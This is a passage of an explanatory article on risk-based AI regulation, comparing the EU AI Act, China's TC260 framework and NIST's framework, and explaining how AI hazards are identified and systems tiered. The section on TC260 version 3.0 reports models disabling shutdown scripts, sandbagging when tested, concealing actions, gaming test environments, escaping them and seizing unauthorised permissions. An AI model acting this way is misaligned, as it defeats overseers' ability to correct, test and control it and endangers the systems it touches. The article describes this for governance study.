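# Risk-based regulation of AI: how hazards are identified, graded and countered, and who must do what

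## What does it mean to regulate AI by risk?

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence applies stricter rules to AI systems that could do more harm. A spam filter and a program that scores loan applicants may use much the same mathematics, but a mistake by the filter can make someone miss an email, while a mistake by the scoring program can prevent someone from buying a home. A risk-based law therefore places few or no duties on the filter's maker but requires the scoring program's maker to test it, document it and monitor it after the sale. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows this principle, and official bodies in China and the United States have published voluntary frameworks based on the same idea.

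### Hazard, risk, residual risk and tier

The deep water in a garden swimming pool is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, whoever lives in the house. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and it changes with the surroundings. A pool beside a nursery school is a far greater risk than the same pool behind a retired couple's locked gate. A fence makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, because someone may leave the gate open. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

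Suppose a town council has four inspectors for ten thousand pools. It might leave paddling pools alone, require a fence around private pools, and require a fence, a lifeguard and a yearly inspection at public ones. Each of these classes is a risk tier, a group with its own set of duties.

The AI Act uses the words in much the same way. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but leaves open how to combine them. Engineers often multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000 both score €1,000. Most people would not treat those prospects alike, and the calculation means even less when the harm is a wrongful arrest. The Act does not define "hazard", but *Article 9*, in the European Commission's updated text, uses the word. It requires the makers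 of certain systems to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, until it is "judged to be acceptable". It is hard to settle who judges this and by what measure.

With AI, the hazard is usually harder to see than water. It may be biased training data or a model's ability to explain how to build a weapon. As with water, how much harm it can do varies with the surroundings. Software that confuses similar faces is a nuisance in a holiday photo album but a serious danger in a police investigation, which is why so much of the law depends on what a system is for.

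### Where the idea comes from

Risk-based regulation was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers believed that too much regulation was holding industry back. The argument for it was that regulators seldom have the time or staff to look at everything, so they should look hardest where harm is most likely and most serious, and let businesses that pose little risk get on with their work.

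European meat inspection is one of Fry's examples. Farmers and slaughterhouses have to share information about food risks, and when an examination of an animal or carcass finds a sign of risk, a further examination follows. Risk here means the presence of bacteria that make people ill, such as salmonella, which a laboratory can measure. Fry suggests that the scandal over mad cow disease may explain why the sector adopted this approach.

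Financial regulators use a looser version. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, began to work this way in 1999. It accepts that some failures will happen and tries to make them less likely. Firms do much of the work, in three layers. The managers who run the business must identify and control its risks and may not delegate that job. Separate risk specialists build the control systems and challenge the managers. Independent reviewers then tell the board every year whether the firm followed its own framework, and every three years whether the framework itself is sound. In environmental protection, England's Environment Agency for years scored industrial sites on how dangerous their processes were and how well the operators ran them, and used the scores to set fees and plan inspections.

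The regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, whose work Fry draws on, identify five tasks in any such scheme. The regulator has to decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk to tolerate, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and assign institutions and resources to those categories. Measurement cannot settle whose harm counts or how much of it is tolerable, and AI regimes answer these questions differently. The AI Act's risk management rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The current Chinese framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), protects the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and the survival of humanity. It also lists the risk that other countries will cut off the supply of chips and software, which the European rules do not.

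Fry also finds that scholars and officials have never agreed on what "risk-based" means. In the British version, regulators used risk mainly to decide where to send their own staff. The AI Act instead writes the risk tiers into law. *Recital 26* of its preamble, in the European Commission's edition, states the aim as tailoring the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the tiers as an attempt to reconcile precaution, which means preventing grave harm before the evidence is complete, with proportionality, which means sparing low-risk uses a pointless burden. Writing the tiers into statute makes them predictable for companies but slow to change. An inspector can change next month's visits after one bad laboratory result, whereas a legislature needs years to amend a law. The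 EU has reduced this delay a little by having the Commission review the list of high-risk uses every year and letting it change the list without a new statute.

### Four steps

Regulating AI by risk involves four steps, whatever instrument is used. The first is to identify the hazards. The second is to grade them, either by placing each risk on an ordered scale or by placing the whole system in a tier. The third is to lower the risks with technical countermeasures, such as filtering training data or labelling outputs. The fourth is to make someone responsible for each step.

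Software that ranks job applications shows how the steps connect. Say a developer trained it on ten years of hiring decisions from a company that mostly hired men. The skewed record is the hazard. To grade the risk, one would ask how often the software ranks qualified women too low, how that affects their prospects, and how many employers will buy it. The EU legislature has already done part of this grading by listing CV-sorting as a high-risk use. Countermeasures might include rebalancing the data, measuring error rates separately for women and men, and having a recruiter review the rejections.

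The duties then fall on several parties. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system at work, here the employer. A person who uses AI privately is not a deployer. The software may also be built on a model that a third company, the model developer, trained, and the provider may know little about how that company trained it.

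For high-risk systems, the European Commission's text of Article 9 turns identifying, grading and countering into a loop that lasts as long as the system does:

- The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended.
- It estimates those risks, and also the ones that foreseeable misuse would bring.
- It adds whatever the data from systems already in use reveal.
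- It adopts measures, and reviews them regularly.

The measures have an order of preference. The provider should first design out risks as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the deployers. It must test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. One clause limits this process to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so a seller of hiring software would hardly have to consider how automated hiring affects the labour market as a whole.

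### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every EU member state. Before the EU adopted it, regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels. At the top are practices that it bans, some of them with exceptions. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, counts nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. (The statute itself lists these as two separate bans.)

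High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal only on strict conditions. The European Commission's examples include exam scoring, CV-sorting, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider must, among other things, run a risk management system, keep logs, look after the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets the requirements, a check the Act calls conformity assessment. The tests for placing a system in this tier are intricate and need a separate discussion.

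The next tier down covers systems whose main danger is that people will not realise what they are dealing with. Their makers and users have transparency duties, such as making clear that a chatbot is not a person and labelling deepfakes. Everything else counts as minimal risk and carries no tier-specific duties. When preparing its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this lowest tier. The figure predates the spread of chatbots, so it is a poor guide to the mix of systems on sale in 2026. The tiers can also overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be subject to both the high-risk duties and the transparency ones.

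This scheme works for systems with a specific purpose, but it works badly for a model that can write poetry, debug software and explain chemistry, and whose maker cannot know what customers will build on it. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter for such models; the member states and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many other systems. The model alone is not a system, since it still needs something like a user interface. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

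All providers of general-purpose models have some duties. Providers of the most capable models have more, because of what the Act calls systemic risk. This is large-scale risk that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities" and can spread through everything built on the model. Capabilities count as high-impact when they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

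The duties take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the schedule. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, lists as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment added the ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material and postponed the high-risk duties. With those changes, the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its answers to common questions are as follows.

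| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
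| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025; deadline for at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test setting) in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

The postponement is sixteen months for the listed uses and a year for products. In recital 40 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators attribute it to delays in setting up national authorities and, above all, in producing technical standards. Harmonised standards matter because a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, and the European Parliament's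 briefing found that only one standard, on quality management, was finished by October 2026. Whether the postponement was wise is disputed.

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk tier, which contains most of its detailed requirements, does not yet bind anyone, so there is no record of how well it works. The duties will also take effect gradually, because a system already on the market when they begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

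### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's framework has no legal force. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, and has rewritten it every year. The committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's announcement of the latest version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration among the contributors, along with research institutes and companies. The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title, *anquan*, also means security, which helps explain why the framework lists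 hacking and supply chains alongside biased outputs.

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covered risks inherent in the technology and risks from its application. Version 2.0 added grading and a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from the European standards expert posted in China, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where an organisation uses the AI, how intelligent the system is and how widely it operates. Version 3.0 keeps a grading appendix and adds a separate risk management framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

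Version 2.0 also rearranged the practical guidance. Version 1.0 had a separate list of recommendations for each kind of actor, such as developers, service providers and users. Since version 2.0, the guidance has followed the life cycle of a system, and the stages in 3.0 are research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. SESEC considers this an advantage because guidance that covers a product from start to finish is less likely to leave a gap. But a company that trains a model and also runs a service on it must collect its duties from several chapters, and where two companies share a stage, someone still has to work out which of them must act. Under the 3.0 principles, however, developers, service providers and users should have clear responsibilities.

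*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that companies have reason to follow voluntary guidance in China because it tends to turn into binding standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a map of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee was recruiting organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

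Still, some items in the framework may not become binding rules. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing gives development more weight than risk. The text of 3.0 supports their point about priorities, since it lists promoting AI innovation as the first task.

### The NIST framework in the United States

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Department of Commerce, is voluntary too. NIST published it in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, sells or uses AI, and arranged it around four functions:

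- Govern: set policies, give people responsibility for AI risks, and build habits of taking them seriously.
- Map: establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: analyse and track the risks with tests, numbers or expert judgement.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and put money and staff behind the response.

In NIST's framework, mapping corresponds roughly to identifying hazards, measuring to grading them, managing to countering them, and governing to assigning duties, although these duties fall on people inside one organisation. Sheehan and Singer liken the Chinese framework to NIST's as guidance that could feed into later standards or rules. The two differ in how risks are graded. NIST's has no set tiers and no fixed level of tolerable risk; each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, given its business and the laws that apply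 to it. A company can therefore carry out all four functions carefully and still accept a risk that a competitor using the same framework would refuse.

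## How are the hazards of AI identified and sorted?

A company has to work out what could go wrong before it can decide how much risk to accept. In China, the standards committee TC260 has listed hazards for AI in general, from mislabelled training data to the loss of human control. The EU's legislators instead listed uses of AI that worried them, such as hiring and exam scoring, and left each provider to find the hazards in its own product.

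### China's three classes

In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 sorts the hazards of AI into three classes. The first comes from flaws in AI as information technology, the second from people misusing it as a tool, and the third from the changes it can bring to society as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence. The committee calls its entries risks, though most are strictly hazards. An organisation judges how serious they are later, when it grades them on the framework's five levels.

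Inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. The best known is hallucination, when a model presents something false or invented as fact. According to TC260, this happens because a model uses limited data and statistics to approximate a complicated world, so its judgements can never be wholly reliable. If developers add synthetic data, meaning training material generated by AI, without checking it, errors accumulate and the model fails to learn rare cases. Flaws in the chips or underlying software can also let an attacker steal the model or tamper with it.

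Application risks arise when people use AI. An AI agent with too many permissions may open files it should not open. A sudden change in light may cause a robot to misread its surroundings and hurt somebody. TC260's first version gives a more everyday example, in which an office worker leaks a business secret by typing internal information into a chatbot.

Derivative risks are effects on society as a whole, including its structure, environment, culture and ethics, and possibly the loss of human control over AI. Version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer describe it, warns that demand for traditional labour will fall sharply and that people who rely on AI tools may lose the capacity to learn and do research on their own. A list of flaws and misuses would leave out these risks because they can arise without either. For example, a translation program that is accurate, secure and honestly sold can still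 put translators out of work.

The classes overlap. A model that breaks out of its test environment and attacks a real system appears in version 3.0 as an inherent flaw, and much the same event appears under application risks, as a threat to cybersecurity. This repetition does little harm in a checklist, but it makes the number of entries a poor guide to the amount of danger.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other lists, including the AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks by who or what caused them, whether they were caused on purpose, and when. If an attacker corrupts training data, TC260's scheme classes this as a data risk, while the repository classes it as deliberate and human-caused. The repository's approach helps readers identify whom to guard against, while TC260's helps them find the part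 that needs fixing. TC260 also pairs each class of risk with its own countermeasures.

### What each version added

Version 1.0 had 26 entries, thirteen for inherent hazards and thirteen for hazards from application. They already included automated cyberattacks, AI that helps non-experts design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that tries to seize control from humans. In these areas, later versions mostly expanded on hazards the committee had named in 2024.

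On jobs, Version 1.0 had one vague line about AI transforming "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", while Version 2.0 stated that AI reduces the value of labour in production. On weapons, Version 2.0 explained that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Terrorists might then get at this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. According to Sheehan and Singer, this is perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably takes in such knowledge.

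Version 2.0 also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download and alter the model. A flaw in the original can then spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Chinese developers had released many such models by then, so this was a hazard of the country's own industry. Version 3.0 adds that nobody can send a fix to every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules and users can't adjust them.

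The main additions in 3.0 concern AI that can take actions. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted by China Daily, sees a structural shift because what agents do in virtual space now affects the real world. The four entries on agents cover their permissions, planning, tools and memory. False information planted in an agent's memory can distort its later decisions. Another four entries cover robots and other machines with AI inside. One describes how the failure of a single machine in an automated warehouse or vehicle fleet could spread to the others.

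Version 3.0 also covers cyberattacks more fully. It keeps the danger described in version 1.0, a human attacker who uses AI to work faster, and adds an agent that breaks the rules to complete a legitimate task and attacks a computer system without being told to. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report from September 2026 in Gulf News, suggests that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among the government's worries.

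Version 3.0 also has a box on unexpected model behaviour, based on industry reports. Some models, when ordered to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others detected that they were being tested and lowered their performance or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. Others exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it, and broke into real systems.

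The classification of this behaviour has changed. In 2024, the committee listed AI "autonomously acquiring external resources" under future ethical risks, in the same sentence as AI becoming self-aware. In 2026, models that obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation appeared in the first class, among ordinary model defects.

### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

The EU's AI Act designates certain areas of use as high-risk but contains no catalogue of hazards. Article 9 leaves it to each provider of a high-risk system to identify that system's "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks.

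The law classes exam scoring as a high-risk use, but it doesn't specify how a particular program for marking school essays might go wrong. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, Article 9 requires the company selling the program to describe the system, where it will operate, and the knowledge and training of its users. The company can then consider what might go wrong in that setting. The program may give low marks to good essays written in an unusual style. Students may discover that long words earn points, or hide an instruction to the software in their essays. Tired teachers may accept every mark without reading the essay.

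The word "reasonably" means that a provider doesn't have to predict every hazard, but it would struggle to call a flaw unforeseeable if researchers had already published it. More hazards therefore become foreseeable as knowledge grows, without a parliament having to vote on each one.

The drawback is that the search depends on the imagination of the company that wants to sell the product, and every hazard the company finds makes more work for it. A general list like TC260's helps, because a hazard is harder to overlook when someone else has written it down. A European provider is free to use the Chinese list as a prompt, but the derivative class would be of little use, since Article 9 barely covers effects on society as a whole.

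### How many of the Act's duties concern AI hazards?

The Act does name some hazards in its rules on data, human oversight and security. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) sets out to count them. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split the articles that set the requirements for high-risk systems into single obligations. They first followed the Act's own division into paragraphs, points and sub-points, then split any that held several duties, using verbs such as "shall" and "must" to tell the duties apart. This gave 111 candidates. They removed 24 that placed no duty of their own on companies, such as permissions, rules for the European Commission and sentences that only introduce a list, which left 87 obligations.

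Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 obligations into three categories: those that directly address a source of risk specific to AI, those that require a process, and those that require a document. The raters first practised on 21 of the obligations, and the team revised the instructions until the raters agreed well enough. Each rater then classified all 87 independently and noted how confident they were. A majority vote, weighted by confidence, decided each obligation's category.

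| Subject of the article | Obligations | AI-specific risk source | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Data (Art. 10) | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Record-keeping (Art. 12) | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
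| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Of the 87 obligations, 27 (31%) directly address an AI-specific source of risk. The reliability of that figure depends partly on whether other people would sort the obligations the same way. Schnitzer and colleagues measured agreement among four raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Overall kappa was 0.69, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. For the AI-specific category it was 0.61, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on the equivalent measure for two people. All four raters worked at the same institution, and none took part as a legal expert. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows consistency, not correctness. They also used the Act as it stood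 before the 2026 amendment.

The 31% figure is more useful as a measure of how far the legislators named the hazards themselves than as proof that the Act is mostly paperwork, because the count gives every obligation the same weight. Printing the provider's contact details in the instructions counts as one obligation, and so does finding all the foreseeable risks of a system, which could take a team months. All eighteen obligations in Article 9 count as process because they require the provider to look for hazards without naming any.

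The researchers derived 40 sources of risk from the text, including mislabelled data, data poisoning, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The gaps that Schnitzer and colleagues found include distribution shift, when the world changes until it no longer resembles the training data, and emergent behaviour, which nobody designed. Much of the material that TC260 added in 2026 concerns emergent behaviour. A European provider that checked only for the hazards named in the Act could miss it, although Article 9 would still require the provider to deal with it if it was foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, a company selling agents would probably struggle to argue that it wasn't foreseeable.

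### How people look for hazards

Most searches for hazards begin with a list or a questionnaire. Canada's questionnaire, described by Irigoyen and colleagues, is one of the more demanding. Since 2019, teams on federal projects that automate decisions about people have had to answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before launch, on such things as the purpose of the design, the sources of the data, and whether a human can step in. The government publishes the results, so outsiders can object. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for developers of advanced models. METR, an evaluation group, wrote it for an imaginary company and based it mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It too puts identification before analysis and any decision to accept a risk.

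A questionnaire covers only the hazards its writers thought of. Scenario analysis goes further by asking people to imagine a course of events. One version is the fault tree, which starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have applied it to society-wide risks from AI. Suppose a student with a good essay fails the exam. For that to happen, the software must have marked the essay too low, the teacher must have let the mark stand, and the appeal must have failed. Each of these failures has its own causes, which form the next row of branches. The exercise can reveal that two safeguards share a weakness. For example, if the teacher and the appeals officer both look at the software's score before they read the essay, the appeal is a weaker check than it seems.

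Testing before release can reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that the content and scenarios of tests should change as the technology does. Li also described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same broadcast, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safety guardrails.

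More testing won't solve everything, either. If a model can detect a test and behave differently in it, as TC260's box describes, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk and predicting effects on society among the problems researchers still need to work on. Regulators who ask companies to identify such hazards are therefore asking for something that specialists can't yet do reliably.

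Incident reports show what happened outside the laboratory, but only after the fact and only if somebody discloses it. Companies have a reason to keep embarrassing failures to themselves. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested in the CCTV broadcast that industry bodies should collect cases and circulate incident notices so that companies can learn from each other's accidents.

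People affected by a system may know things that its makers don't. A student who dictates essays because of a disability could point out that the marking software penalises transcription errors, which an engineer might never notice. Some assessment methods make room for this knowledge. AIRA, a tool mentioned by Irigoyen and colleagues, prioritises structured communication with people who have a stake in the system. They also find that assessment methods often remain theoretical or confined to one field, with little testing across different kinds of organisation. So there isn't much evidence on which method finds the most hazards, and for now it is probably sensible to combine several.

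### Out of date, or political?

Critics can object that any official list describes last year's technology. Version 3.0's account of models breaking out of tests is based on incidents that had already happened. By October 2026, Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, was describing a run of such incidents and arguing that American and Chinese companies need direct channels to share safety information. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, also see a gap in how the EU governs autonomous agents in cyberspace. They call for a strategy to monitor these agents in real time, which even an up-to-date list could not do.

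TC260 replies that it rewrites the framework every year, which it likens to running alongside the technology. Each new version has added hazards that had recently become pressing, which partly supports this, but a year is a long time in this field. TC260 can update the framework this quickly partly because it is voluntary. If every new entry bound companies at once, they would have to redesign their products each autumn and would surely object. The yearly updates may also have an institutional motive. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that they help the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence over AI policy.

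Yearly revision does less to answer the complaint that some entries are political judgements. Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI, close to defective chips, and accuses "certain countries" (the wording in the English text of version 1.0) of maliciously disrupting the supply chain. But an export ban is a government's decision, not a flaw in the technology. Version 1.0 also told Chinese developers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models abroad, so it treated export controls as a hazard only when other countries imposed them. A hospital that suddenly loses updates for its diagnostic software does face a real hazard, whoever is to blame, and the entry could have covered this by listing "interruption of supply" instead.

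The entry on "cognitive warfare" in version 1.0 is a harder case. It covers fake news and videos, social media bots that set the public agenda, and interference in other countries' internal affairs. Researchers can detect bots and fake videos, and many governments worry about them. But version 1.0 also lists "ideological security" among the things AI-generated content may threaten, and no test can establish when that has happened. Since the control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, such entries can't be dismissed as rhetoric.

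The EU's list of high-risk uses also rests on political judgements about which decisions matter most in a person's life. An elected parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on that list, whereas TC260, a Chinese standards committee, works under the guidance of a regulator. A company outside China can still use TC260's entries on poisoned data or agents' memory and ignore those on geopolitics. The geopolitical entries may last longer, since the one on export controls dates from 2024 and the committee extended it in 2026 to cover services.

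## How is an AI system assigned to a risk tier?

Identifying a product's hazards does not determine which rules apply to it. Under the AI Act, the provider determines this by applying a fixed series of legal tests to its system. Under the Chinese framework, organisations weigh several factors to assign a grade. In Taiwan, the regulator of each sector decides.

The first test is whether the AI Act applies at all. The system must count as AI, which means roughly that it infers how to produce its outputs instead of only following rules that people wrote. A spreadsheet that adds up interviewers' marks using weights a manager chose falls outside the Act, even if its totals determine who gets the job. The system must also have a link to the EU, for instance because someone sells it there or people there use its output. Military systems and those built only for scientific research are exempt.

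### Banned practices

The first step is to check the system against Article 5, which contains the bans, because a system that matches one usually needs no further classification. Besides the practices described earlier, such as social scoring, the European Commission's list of nine banned practices includes harmfully manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, predicting that an individual will commit a crime, using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and identifying people remotely in real time in public places for the police.

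Some products match a ban on their description alone. For example, the newest ban, which takes effect in December 2026, covers apps that undress people in photographs without their consent. Other bans require a judgement about harm. Exploiting a vulnerability is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that someone then has to assess how probable that harm is in the particular case. Suppose a loan app detects when users are desperate for money and offers them credit at that moment. Whether the ban covers it depends on the interest rate, how many borrowers default and what happens to them afterwards, which an assessor can't determine from the code.

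Several bans also have exceptions. Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) sorts these by their justification. For some, legislators weighed the harm against another interest. For example, they banned software that infers employees' emotions at work, but allowed it for medical or safety reasons. The software is just as intrusive in those cases, but they thought the purpose could justify it. Other exceptions cover uses that aren't excessively dangerous to begin with. The exception in the clause on predicting crime seems to be of this sort, since it lets police use software to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts.

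### Products and listed uses

A system that isn't banned can become high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), concerns products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI must be such a product itself or a safety component of one, and that law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot would normally qualify. If the law lets a manufacturer certify its own product, the AI inside it doesn't become high-risk by this route.

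Here the AI Act relies on classifications already made under other laws. This helps because the EU's medical device rules, for example, sort devices into classes by detailed criteria that regulators have decades of practice in applying. But any mistakes in the older classifications, which were seldom designed with machine learning in mind, also carry over into the AI Act.

The second way, in Article 6(2), depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists eight areas:

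- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each of these areas covers only a list of particular uses. In employment, the list includes software that analyses and filters applications or evaluates candidates, but not a chatbot that answers questions about the pension scheme. The list for essential services includes credit scoring but expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud, although a false fraud alarm can also cut someone off from a bank account.

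The Commission may add a use to the list if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider, among other things, how widely people use such systems, how many people they could harm, whether those people can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse a wrong decision. The Commission makes this broad assessment of risk for a whole type of use, and a provider checks whether its product is on the list.

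### The exception, and where it stops

A listed use is only presumed to be high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. In a recruitment department, they might look like this:

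- **A narrow procedural task:** the software converts CVs into a common layout.
- **Improving finished human work:** it corrects the grammar of a letter that a recruiter has written.
- **Finding patterns in past decisions:** it flags that one recruiter rejects far more people than colleagues do, and leaves the earlier decisions alone unless a person properly reviews them.
- **Preparatory work:** it translates references before anyone assesses the candidate.

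The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a system that does this for a listed use is always high-risk, however minor its part in the decision. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work, health or reliability.

This makes the boundary sharper than the four conditions alone would. Suppose customers ask for the CV converter to show a percentage beside each name for how well the applicant matches the post. The feature might take a programmer a week to add, and the company may describe it as a convenience. But the program would now evaluate people, so the provider would lose the exception and take on all the high-risk duties.

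Providers have much more discretion in judging whether a system poses significant risk if it does not profile people. Gasiola and colleagues note that the four conditions indicate when significant risk may be absent, but that the Act gives no general criteria for deciding this. A program that summarises asylum files for an official could count as preparatory, but it could also influence the official's decision by what it leaves out.

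The provider must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required the provider to register the exempted system in the EU database, so that the public could see who had used the exception.

### Why the pyramid misleads

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply to systems that interact directly with people, that generate synthetic text, images, sound or video, or that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The Commission shows these systems as the "limited risk" layer of a four-layer pyramid, between high and minimal risk. The pyramid seems to place each system in one layer, with the duties of that layer.

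Gasiola argues that the pyramid is wrong in two places. The transparency duties are separate from the tiers, so they can apply to a system whether or not it is high-risk. The pyramid also has no level for a system that is intended for a listed use but qualifies for the Article 6(3) exception. Its provider must justify and document the exception, which the provider of a spam filter need not do. Gasiola therefore treats "non-high risk" as a separate level.

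The law's risk tiers do not form a strict pyramid, as emotion recognition shows. An employer who uses it to judge staff morale breaks the law. If the same employer uses it for a genuine safety reason, an exception lifts the ban, but the system is still normally high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition. Article 50 then also requires the employer to inform the people exposed to it.

Gasiola proposes replacing the pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. The table sets out the order of the tests in a similar way.

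| Question | Provision | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI, with a link to the EU and no exemption? | Articles 2 and 3 | Continue; if no, the Act does not apply |
| Does it match a ban, with no exception? | Article 5 | Prohibited |
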